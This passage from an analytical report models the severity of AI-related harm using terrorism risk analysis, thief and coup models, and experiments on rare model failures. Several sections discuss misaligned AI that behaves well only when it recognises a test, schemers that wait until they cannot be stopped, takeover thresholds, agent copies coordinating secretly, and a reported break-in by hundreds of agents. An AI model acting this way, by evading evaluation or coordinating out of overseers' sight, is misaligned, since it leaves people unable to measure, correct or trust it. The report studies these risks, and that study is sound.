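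A very heavy tail can also produce that cluster by itself, because harm can't exceed the death of everyone. With k = 18.5 in the same version, α is about 1.05, and a disaster that kills at least 1% of humanity has a 78% chance of killing everyone. That matches Levin's forecast, although the underlying curve is a power law.

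## Models of attackers as strategic agents

Human attackers choose between plans, like the AI systems in the agent models above, and they also learn about their targets. Terrorism analysts have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether to model those choices or simply assign each kind of attack a probability, as one would for earthquakes.

### The bioterrorism dispute

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by the danger they posed. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. The analysts built an *event tree*, a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack, from the decision to mount one to its consequences. Dozens of experts estimated the probabilities of the branches, such as the chance that terrorists would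 select a particular target or pathogen. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along a path to get the chance of that scenario, and used mathematical models of disease to estimate its death toll. Engineers had developed this approach, *probabilistic risk analysis*, for nuclear reactors.

The department asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review the assessment. The resulting National Academies report, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, harshly criticises the assessment because its tree made terrorists' decisions random, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage each choice would do. It advises the department to use *intelligent-adversary analysis*, which models terrorists as opponents who observe defences and choose whatever best serves their goals.

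Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, illustrate the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to it using planes. Multiplying the two probabilities by the number of deaths would have given a very small expected number of deaths, and the threat would have looked insignificant.

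The mistake is to give the deadliest scenario no more probability than the others, not to multiply a small probability by a large death toll. That product is the correct expected loss for one scenario, and adding up the products for all the scenarios gives the correct total. Suppose terrorists have 100 possible plans, one of which would kill 3,000 people and the rest ten each. If experts treat all the plans as equally likely, the expected toll is about 40. If the terrorists know the tolls and want as many deaths as possible, they will choose the deadliest plan, and the expected toll is 3,000.

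How attackers choose plans therefore changes the whole severity distribution. If they choose at random, attacks vary in severity as much as the available plans do, with many small attacks and an occasional huge one. A well-informed attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible always picks the deadliest plan, so severity no longer varies.

One of the committee's proposed models includes this kind of attacker. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The attacker wants to maximise what the defender wants to minimise. The committee cites a captured al-Qaeda manual in support of this assumption, but accepts that other terrorists may have different priorities, in which case the defender will do better than the model predicts. The assumption is therefore sensible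 for planning defences, but a poor guide to how severe attacks usually are, because it gives the attacker the most dangerous goal.

### Probabilities for other people's decisions

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the department's approach. (Barry Ezell is not the Ezell who wrote about incidents with AI agents.) In their view, a probability expresses what an analyst believes, so analysts can assign one to a terrorist's decision as well as to an earthquake. They would base these probabilities on current defences and available intelligence, and revise them when the defences change.

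They also argue that stating probabilities as numbers prevents misunderstandings. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write it, meant a 65% chance, but the State Department had understood a much lower one. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The example is a good argument for numbers, but it also shows how much experts can differ on the same evidence.

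Ezell and colleagues use a common formula for the risk from an attack:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula N × P × h to AI misuse. It has the same form as the older formula, but uses the number of attempts instead of the probability of an attempt. Objections to the older formula therefore also apply to this one, unless the modeller re-estimates N and P whenever defences change.

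*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes several such objections. One is that an estimate can change the behaviour it describes. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult. He carries out the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked highest do not happen.

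Another objection is that an attacker's chance of success depends on his patience. Suppose the chance varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the attacker acts on the first day it exceeds his threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, he waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. With a threshold of 0.1, he usually acts at once and succeeds 55% of the time. So even an analyst who knew everything about the defences couldn't work out the second term of the formula without knowing how patient the attacker was.

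### What the attacker can find out

In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or split the defence between them, which cuts both tolls to 200,000. Neither option affects the chance of success, which is all the attacker cares about.

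If he has nothing but these odds to go on, he chooses B. Guarding only B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives in expectation, while splitting the defence saves 480,000. Now suppose he can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and he goes ahead. Otherwise he switches to A, which works 30% of the time. Guarding only B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence saves

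0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans and prefers A if both will work. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can research | Only B guarded | Defence split |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't calculate a single correct probability of attack. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which in this case is a split defence.

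They add that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because 28% of the time he finds that neither will work and doesn't attack. But the attacks he gives up would have failed anyway. The chance of a successful attack is 60% if he can research neither plan and 72% if he can research B or both. An AI system that helped criminals test their plans might likewise reduce the number of attacks but increase the number that succeed, which would look like an improvement in a record of attempts.

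The attacker's goal matters as much as his information. Suppose he wants to maximise expected deaths and can see the defences. If the defender guards only B, the attacker switches to A, because a 30% chance of killing a million people yields more expected deaths than even a certainty of killing 100,000. Expected deaths are then 300,000, whether or not he can research B. With a split defence, they are at most 144,000.

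None of this refutes the use of probabilities. An analyst who knew that the attacker could research B would estimate a 60% chance of an attack using B, which would be certain to succeed, and a 40% chance of an attack using A, which would have a 30% chance of success. The standard formula would then give the right answer. Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox's *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) answers that analysts can't consider what terrorists know if the terrorists know more than the analysts do.

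Reinhardt and Jha, in *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, blame the failures on poor practice and think that Bayesian probability can handle uncertainty about an adversary. The department still uses event trees to analyse nuclear terrorism, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

### Modelling the attacker with uncertainty

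*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) compares the usual treatment of uncertain hazards with a model in which the defender moves, the attacker responds and the defender moves again. Parnell says in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. He and his co-authors would still use probabilities for attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack.

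Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, apply several techniques to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They find that directly estimating the probabilities of an attacker's decisions is complex, especially when he adapts to the defences. Modelling his decision breaks the task into parts and shows how the risk shifts when he adapts. Because the comparison uses an illustrative example, it can show that the methods disagree but not which one better predicts real attacks.

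*Adversarial risk analysis* assigns probabilities to an attacker's actions, as Ezell wants, but derives them from the attacker's goals and beliefs, as the committee wanted. In one example from Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, a defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and a terrorist decides whether to attempt a hijacking. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals on board and 0.8 if there aren't. With the values that Rios and Rios Insua give the defender, the marshals are worth their cost if the chance of an attempt is above 31%.

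To estimate that chance, the defender builds a model of the terrorist's decision. She doesn't know his values or beliefs, so she draws them at random from ranges she finds plausible, works out what he would do in each case, and counts how often he attacks. In a simplified version, success is worth 1 to him, failure is worth 0, and staying at home is worth an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of marshals, he expects a 45% chance of success, and he attacks if staying at home is worth less than 0.45. The defender therefore puts the chance of an attempt at 45% and deploys the marshals.

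The terrorist's guess about the marshals depends on what he thinks the defender believes about him, and so on. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that both sides know each other's goals and beliefs, or at least start from the same probabilities. Rios and Rios Insua consider this assumption unrealistic for terrorists, who conceal what they can. They follow the regress for as many steps as the defender's information supports, and then use a distribution that expresses ignorance.

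For the severity of misalignment, the procedure could in principle supply a probability for each goal that a system might have, which agent models lack. If the analyst is sure of the agent's goal, the model may give a single action and one size of harm, but uncertainty about the goal spreads the probability over actions that cause different amounts of harm. A smooth severity distribution could then reflect the analyst's ignorance about one agent rather than variety among agents. The National Academies' 2023 report also warns that the method might suit a few actors whose goals the analyst knows fairly well, but would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists. It would also be hard to use for an AI system with unknown goals.

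### What the attacker wants

If two-peaked distributions came from agent models as such, a model of human attackers should produce them whatever the attackers wanted. It doesn't.

A thief decides how much to steal, and each extra dollar makes detection a little more likely. Let x be the amount and e^(-hx) the chance of escape, where h measures how fast the risk rises. If the thief escapes he keeps x, and if the police catch him he loses something worth L, such as his freedom. His expected gain is

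x e^(-hx) - L(1 - e^(-hx)),

which is largest at x = 1/h - L. If 1/h is $1 million and L is $400,000, he steals $600,000. If L is more than 1/h, he steals nothing. He would always like more money, but the rising risk makes him stop at a moderate amount. The AI system that stole about 100 servers in an earlier example faced the same trade-off, with L = 0 and h of about 0.01.

A would-be ruler has fewer intermediate options, because a general who carries out only part of a coup, such as seizing the radio station, will probably go to prison. As in the threshold model of AI takeover, he acts when his chance of winning is high enough to make the attempt worth more to him than his present position, and he ends up with either control or nothing. If a failed coup does little damage, the distribution of harm has two peaks. Some rulers gain power gradually, though, by packing courts or buying newspapers,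 and a model that included these options would also give intermediate outcomes.

AI could make coups more likely to succeed. At present, soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing to take part. If AI systems did the work of these soldiers and officials, a plotter would need fewer people to agree. In the threshold model, his chances of success rose slowly, so he would act when they were just above his threshold. A sudden rise is more dangerous. If his threshold is 0.3 and a new AI system raises his chances overnight from 0.2 to 0.8, his attempt has an 80% chance of success instead of about 30%.

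A permanent dictatorship could end all political freedom while leaving most people alive, because a ruler usually wants subjects. If harm is measured in deaths, the upper peak could be much lower or missing.

A mass murderer who wants to kill as many people as possible has no reason to stop, so the number he kills depends on his ability. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, that the median attacker kills one person, and that each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies the death toll by ten. Then 16% of attackers kill more than 10 people, 2.3% more than 100, 0.13% more than 1,000 and 0.003% more than 10,000. These death tolls follow a lognormal distribution, which is the main alternative to the power law for describing the terrorism records.

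The effect of AI then depends on which attackers it helps. If it raised every attacker's skill by one standard deviation, attacks with more than 100 deaths would become 7 times as common, and attacks with more than 10,000 deaths 43 times as common. If it only raised weaker attackers to one standard deviation above average skill, every attack would kill at least 10 people, but attacks with more than 10,000 deaths would be no more common. So a rise in less deadly attacks wouldn't by itself show that the worst ones had become more likely.

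However, severity needn't increase smoothly with ability. In a simple epidemic model, each infected person infects R others on average. With R = 0.9, one case leads to about ten in total. With R = 1.5, an epidemic that takes hold infects 58% of the population. Mass murderers whose abilities vary smoothly could therefore produce a distribution of severity with two peaks.

Few real attacks look like the work of capable people trying to cause as many deaths as possible. Either most terrorists have more limited aims or most lack the ability to do worse, and death tolls alone aren't enough to tell which. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts, because better tools would help people who already want mass casualties much more than people who don't.

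### How many optimizers make a heavy tail

Each thief in the model steals one particular amount, but the amounts differ because thieves face different risks of detection. We ignore L and assume that h is equally likely to be any value from 0 to some maximum. A thief then steals more than x if his h is below 1/x, which has a probability proportional to 1/x. The thefts of all thieves together therefore follow a power law with α = 2. Each thief escapes 37% of the time when he steals his best amount, so the successful thefts have the same tail.

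The tail comes from the few thieves who face almost no risk. If even the worst-run bank counts its money once a year, h has a minimum, and the tail ends at 1 over that minimum. If very low values of h are rare, with the chance that h is below a small ε proportional to ε^m for some m > 1, the tail is lighter, with α = 1 + m.

Would-be rulers can also produce a heavy tail, even if each attempt is all-or-nothing, because they might try to seize targets of very different sizes, such as a company, a town or a country. Suppose that the number of targets above a given size is proportional to 1 over that size, and that each target is equally likely to attract an attempt. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the harm follows a power law with α = 2. If the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the target's size, α rises to 2.5. An actuary could therefore fit a smooth curve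 to the harm even though every attempt either succeeded completely or failed.

Pooling also hides information that a defender needs. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, type B attacks succeed more often than type A attacks for both elite attackers (91% against 50%) and ordinary ones (10% against 5%). But the pooled success rate is 46% for A and only 11% for B, because elite attackers have nearly always chosen A and ordinary ones have mostly chosen B. A defender who relies on the pooled rates and strengthens the protection against A may drive elite attackers to B. An AI developer who blocked whichever kind of misuse had the highest recorded success rate could make the same mistake.

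### A tail and a second peak together

Misaligned AI systems could produce a heavy tail in the same way as thieves. If each took about as much as its monitoring allowed, and a few had hardly any monitoring, the pooled harm would follow a power law. This would hold even if the systems were copies of one model, provided that each acted on its own, because h would depend on where each copy ran.

This result depends on the risk of detection rising steeply with the size of the theft. Suppose instead that the chance of escape is (1 + x)^(-b). For large thefts, taking ten times as much then makes escape 10^b times less likely. If b is above 1, the thief does best by taking 1/(b - 1). If b is 1 or less, a larger theft is always worth the extra risk, so he tries to take everything.

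A mixed population can contain both kinds of thief. Imagine a million attempts, by humans or AI systems, each with a million units within reach, and let b be spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. The expected results are:

| Outcome | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| More than 10 units, but not everything | About 2,000 |
| More than 100 units, but not everything | About 24 |
| More than 1,000 units, but not everything | About 0.25 |
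| Everything | About 36 |

(The first three rows overlap, since a theft of more than 100 units also counts as a theft of more than 10.) An actuary who saw only the partial thefts would find a power law with α of about 3. Extending it to a million units would give about a 1 in 4 million chance of even one total loss among the million attempts. In fact there would be about 36 total losses, and almost no thefts of a size between those and the smaller ones. The same population, following the same rule, produces both a heavy tail and a dragon king.

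The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that what failed thieves were trying to take is a better warning sign than the sizes of past losses. A quarter of the thieves try to take everything, and nearly all of them fail. Investigators who could tell how much these thieves had tried to take would anticipate the second peak long before the first total loss. It would also help to measure how quickly the chance of escape falls as the attempted theft grows, since the thief tries to take everything only if that chance falls slowly.

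### What changes if the attacker is an AI

In these models, the attacker's goal largely determines whether a single attempt can have a partial result. A human thief and an AI system that takes extra servers both stop at moderate amounts, while a human plotter or an AI system that wants total control either succeeds completely or fails. The number of attackers, and how much their circumstances differ, determines whether their pooled results form a smooth distribution. Misuse and misalignment do not inherently differ in either respect. For example, thousands of misaligned systems might fail in many small ways, and misuse might consist of a single attempt by a dictator with the only powerful AI system.

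Being an AI matters more directly for secrecy. A human conspiracy grows riskier with every member, because each might talk. If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of informing the police, the plot would stay secret with probability 0.99^700, or less than 0.1%. Copies of one AI model needn't be independent. If one copy keeps the secret, the others may too, so a large operation could be little riskier than a small one. This would lower b in the last model. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that agents can coordinate on this scale, though they didn't escape detection for long.

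But a dictator whose AI agents never inform on him has the same advantage, and can run a conspiracy as large as a misaligned system could. Low values of b come from replacing human accomplices with AI agents, whether a human or an AI chose the goal. Copies of an AI can also fail together, because if one reports the plot, the others may do the same, and a developer who finds a flaw in one can look for it in the rest.

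Only the range of possible goals remains specific to misalignment, and that range includes goals that give an AI system no stake in human survival. Such a goal would make extinction more likely after a successful takeover, but would have much less effect on the takeover's chance of success.

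## Experiments that measure rare and severe model failures

Incident records rarely include the number of times a system could have failed but didn't. Researchers can get that number from experiments, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times and count every answer. So far they have used experiments mostly to measure how often and how consistently models fail, and much less to measure how severe the failures are.

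### Forecasting rare answers

A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. The test will probably miss an answer that comes up once in a million requests, but that answer will almost certainly appear after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such answers from small tests.

The experiments start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. A single answer therefore doesn't show how likely the model is to misbehave.

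They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = -log(-log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the largest of many scores follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the *Gumbel* distribution, which has an exponential upper tail. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ should then fall along a straight line as ψ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to one query in 10,000 or 100,000.

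Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks -log p by the same factor, where p is the highest elicitation probability among the queries. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(-6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(-4). Then -log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would get a harmful answer about one time in 60, compared with about one time in 10,000 for the most dangerous query in the test.

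For comparison, they also fit a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that -log p is lognormal. A bell curve falls off faster than an exponential, and its shape depends mainly on ordinary queries, which may reveal little about extreme ones.

For misuse, the researchers used a model without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They computed the probability that each of four other models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts based on a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

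One exact sentence is a crude proxy for harmful help because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. So Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In some cases, no test query produced the keyword more than half the time, but a later query did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of these cases.

A person who wants to misuse a model can repeat a query many times. If a query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Jones and colleagues found that the overall chance of a harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

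### The same forecast for misaligned actions

For the misalignment experiment, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer writes to adapt a model to a job. The prompts were for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 107 questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own data to other computers. Each question offered two answers, one of them misaligned, and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose the misaligned answer.

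The table converts their average errors into factors, with the bell curve's results in brackets.

| | Misuse | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the highest elicitation probability | Factor of 47 (235) | Factor of 1.14 (1.3) |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% (72%) | 24% (roughly 90%) |
| Typical error in how common high-probability queries are | Factor of 6 (4,500) | Factor of 11 (12,500) |

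Misaligned actions probably look far easier to forecast in the top row because of the format. A model choosing between two answers often gives the misaligned one a substantial probability, which leaves little room for error, whereas the probability of one exact sentence can be tiny. The bottom row is a fairer comparison, and there the method works nearly as well for misaligned actions as for misuse. But its advantage over the bell curve mostly disappeared when Jones and colleagues forecast summary scores over ten questions instead of answers to single questions.

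These results suggest that statistical methods can be applied to misalignment as well as misuse, since the same curve, fitted in the same way, gave useful forecasts for both. But the curve forecasts how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm follows. If one system prompt in 50,000 leads a model to say that it would resist being switched off, the harm could range from none to catastrophic, depending on what the model could actually do to resist.

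Some of the questions are also weak tests of misalignment. In one, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or draft new ones. Drafting new policies counts as power-seeking, though many civil servants would prefer that task for harmless reasons. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it is free to act.

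### When a model recognises a test

The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers can violate this assumption by changing tactics when their first attempts fail, as the terrorists in Brown and Cox's examples do. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt. A company can partly account for changes in use by drawing its test queries from recent conversations.

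The assumption can fail for a misaligned model even if the queries stay the same. If the model detects a test and behaves well because of it, its elicitation probabilities differ between the test and ordinary use.

The size of the resulting error depends on which test queries the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a random nine in ten and always behaves well on those. A test of 1,000 queries then contains only 100 informative ones, so a forecast meant for 100,000 queries applies to only 10,000. In the earlier example, the true chance of misbehaviour on the worst of 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 15 instead of the predicted 1 in 60. Researchers could correct this moderate error if they knew how often the model recognised a test query.

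But the model is unlikely to recognise tests at random. A misaligned model is more likely to misbehave when it has a chance to copy itself to an unguarded computer than when it is asked for a recipe, but that chance also looks much more like a test. If the model recognises only the high-risk queries as tests, the ten highest scores all come from low-risk ones. The line fitted to those scores then describes the wrong tail, and more queries of the same kind wouldn't help.

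This makes the method least reliable for the systems central to the all-or-nothing picture, which Ngo and colleagues expect to behave well until people can no longer stop them. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying the forecasts to live use and treating the highest elicitation probability so far as a running warning. That would catch a model that behaves well only in tests, but not one that behaves well everywhere until a real opportunity arises.

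### Grading wrong answers

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measures how severe errors are as well as how common they are. Wang asked 21 openly available models 10,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, biology and finance. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confidently invented), in steps of 0.5.

Wang describes each model's errors with a law from seismology, in which the number of errors with a severity score of at least m is proportional to 10^(-bm). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were severe. DeepSeek's b was 0.66, so each extra point of severity made its errors 4.5 times rarer, while Ministral's b was 1.12, which made its errors 13 times rarer per point.

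Wang reports clear differences of this kind in 85 of the 210 pairs of models using human ratings, and in 31 using the language models' scores. The count of 31 seems safer to rely on, because people rated only 519 answers from 15 of the models, or about 35 per model.

A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a power law with an upper limit for four, and a plain exponential for four. A power law without an upper limit was never the best fit. Because the scores are not amounts of harm, this doesn't establish that model errors differ from terrorist attacks and cyber losses. If each extra point means ten times as much harm, an exponential distribution of scores becomes a power law in harm, with α = 1 + b. A slope of 0.66 would then give an α of about 1.7, close to the value for data breaches. If each point means a hundred times as much harm, α falls to about 1.3. As with the severity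 ratings for AI incidents, nobody knows the right conversion or the shape of the tail beyond the top of the scale.

The most useful result for an actuary is that errors on easy questions were a poor guide to the number of severe errors on hard ones. Wang fitted b to the errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many errors on hard questions would score 3 or more. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 for four of the 21 models and too low for the other 17. The slope b was almost the same for easy and hard questions, averaging 0.92 and 0.96, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. An insurer who priced AI agents from their record on easy work could similarly estimate the shape of the tail correctly but far underestimate the number of large losses once customers gave the agents harder work.

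Larger models seemed to have heavier tails when Wang chose a separate cutoff for each model, but the trend reversed when Wang used the same cutoff for all of them. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips and that inventions make up a larger share of their serious errors. That may be true, but a trend that changes direction with the cutoff is a weak basis for predicting how future models will fail.

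Factual errors are a poor guide to catastrophic harm. An invented court ruling gets the same score whether a lawyer spots it at once or a judge relies on it. Every correct answer also scores 0, including correct instructions for making a nerve agent.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Whether a failure is better suited to accident statistics or to an agent model may depend on whether the system would do the same thing again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigate this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

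error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely its answers spread around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistake every time.

The measure is simplest for programming tasks, where the model's code either passes or fails each test. If it passes a test in a fraction y of its attempts, bias² is (1 - y)², variance is y(1 - y), and the total is 1 - y, so variance's share of the total is y. Over many tests, the share is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the rest has the same average score as one that passes each test half the time, but the first has a share of 0 and the second has a share of 0.5.

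Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in the first half of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On all of these tasks, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

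Longer attempts at the same question were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. The comparison held the question fixed because long reasoning often just means that a question is hard. A larger reasoning budget made most models' errors slightly more consistent. Averaging several answers had a stronger effect, because it cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

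The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved more at aiming for the lowest point than at moving towards it reliably.

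Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post on the paper gives the example of an AI that is meant to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, the theorems about power-seeking, which assume an agent with one stable goal, describe such systems poorly. Such an accident could still be very large, since its size would depend on what the system was running.

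Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for models that developers train towards a badly chosen goal. Such a model's deviation from what people wanted is bias, and the researchers worry that bias would come to make up most of the error as models improved. They believe the goals in their own tasks were well specified, so their experiments don't test this.

### Objections to the measure

RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this kind of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, but it could still pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that such a model would be much safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time.

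The measure gives every error the same weight, which is its main problem for assessing severity. If RobertM's figures are shares of the error, one part in 1,000 is consistent. If a consistent failure does 10,000 times as much harm as a random one, consistent failures still account for about 91% of the harm.

RobertM also argues that the results on model size lean the other way, since errors became more consistent or stayed the same in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this depends on how the experiments are weighted, and is more confident in the effect of longer reasoning, which RobertM largely accepts. Another author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

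They disagree more deeply about scheming. Sohl-Dickstein says scheming would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM told another commenter that a schemer would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. Both are right, but about different measurements. A scheme adds to the measured bias only if the model carries it out during the experiment, and a model that recognises tests has a strong reason not to. Researchers would then see only its unintended errors, which might well be random.

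The effect of longer reasoning may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can justify several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if nothing about the model made it less consistent. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

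*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds a more basic problem in the multiple-choice experiments on model size. If m is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer, and c is the share that give the correct answer, then bias² is roughly proportional to m - c, and variance to 1 - m. When the most common answer is correct, m equals c, so bias is zero and every error counts as variance. A model that is right in 29 attempts out of 30 therefore has an error-incoherence of about 1, the same as a model that guesses at random.

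Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. If a larger model gives that wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 60% of the time, its error-incoherence rises to 100%, even though it is more reliable. This effect alone could make errors on hard questions seem less consistent as models grow, because larger models get more of those questions right most of the time.

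A commenter on RobertM's post offers some support for the original inference. If AI systems learned skills more reliably than they learned the right goals, their failures in new situations should be competent and consistent, so random failures are evidence against that view. The commenter calls this evidence extremely weak, which seems fair for results from models released in 2025. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies, so an insurer couldn't tell which kind to expect even from a reliable figure.

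### How consistency could change the severity distribution

Consistency matters for severity because many of the worst harms would take a long series of steps. Suppose that an incident begins by harming one person and that each further step harms ten times as many. Ten steps are then enough to reach everyone on Earth. If the system goes on to the next step with probability q each time, the harm roughly follows a power law with

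α = 1 - log₁₀ q,

up to the limit set by the world's population.

| Chance of continuing after each step (q) | α | Incidents that go all the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.004 | 9 in 10 |

A system that misbehaves at random soon switches to doing something else, so q is low and the severity of its incidents has an ordinary heavy tail. A system with a stable wrong goal keeps pursuing it, and nearly every incident ends in total loss if nobody stops it. If most systems never start pursuing such a goal, the distribution of severity has two peaks. The usual descriptions of misuse and misalignment could therefore both come from the same model with different values of q.

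Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts at a task, so they didn't measure q, which depends on what happens within a single attempt. The author who conceded the point about terminology also said that they hadn't studied whether errors within one attempt tend to occur together. A model might settle on a different goal in each attempt and pursue it steadily, in which case both its variance and its q would be high. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face stuck to a joint plan long enough to succeed, so q can't be very low for every recent system.

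A person who misuses an AI can make up for its inconsistency by trying again. If a crime takes ten steps and each attempt at a step works half the time, allowing up to five attempts per step raises the chance of completing a given step from 50% to 97%, and the chance of completing all ten from about 1 in 1,000 to 73%. Random errors therefore protect less against a determined person than against a misaligned system acting alone. But retrying works only if the failures go unnoticed, and most criminals would want to stop long before the tenth step.

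## Scenario estimates and expert forecasts

Analysts can study a harm that has never happened and cannot be safely reproduced by describing it in detail and asking people to estimate its cost or probability. American insurers do this every year for terrorism, and forecasters have done it for human extinction. Because the procedure works for very different hazards, it offers another way to check how much of the contrast between misuse and misalignment comes from the methods used to study them.

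### The Treasury's imaginary attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $45 billion. According to a report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), insurers then realised that they lacked the data to model or price terrorism reliably, and many raised their premiums or stopped covering it. In 2002 Congress created a federal backstop, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. According to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), once total losses are large enough, the government covers 80% of an insurer's losses above its deductible. Neither the government nor insurers have to pay for insured losses above $100 billion in a year. The law therefore removes the tail of the severity distribution for insurers, but victims still bear those losses.

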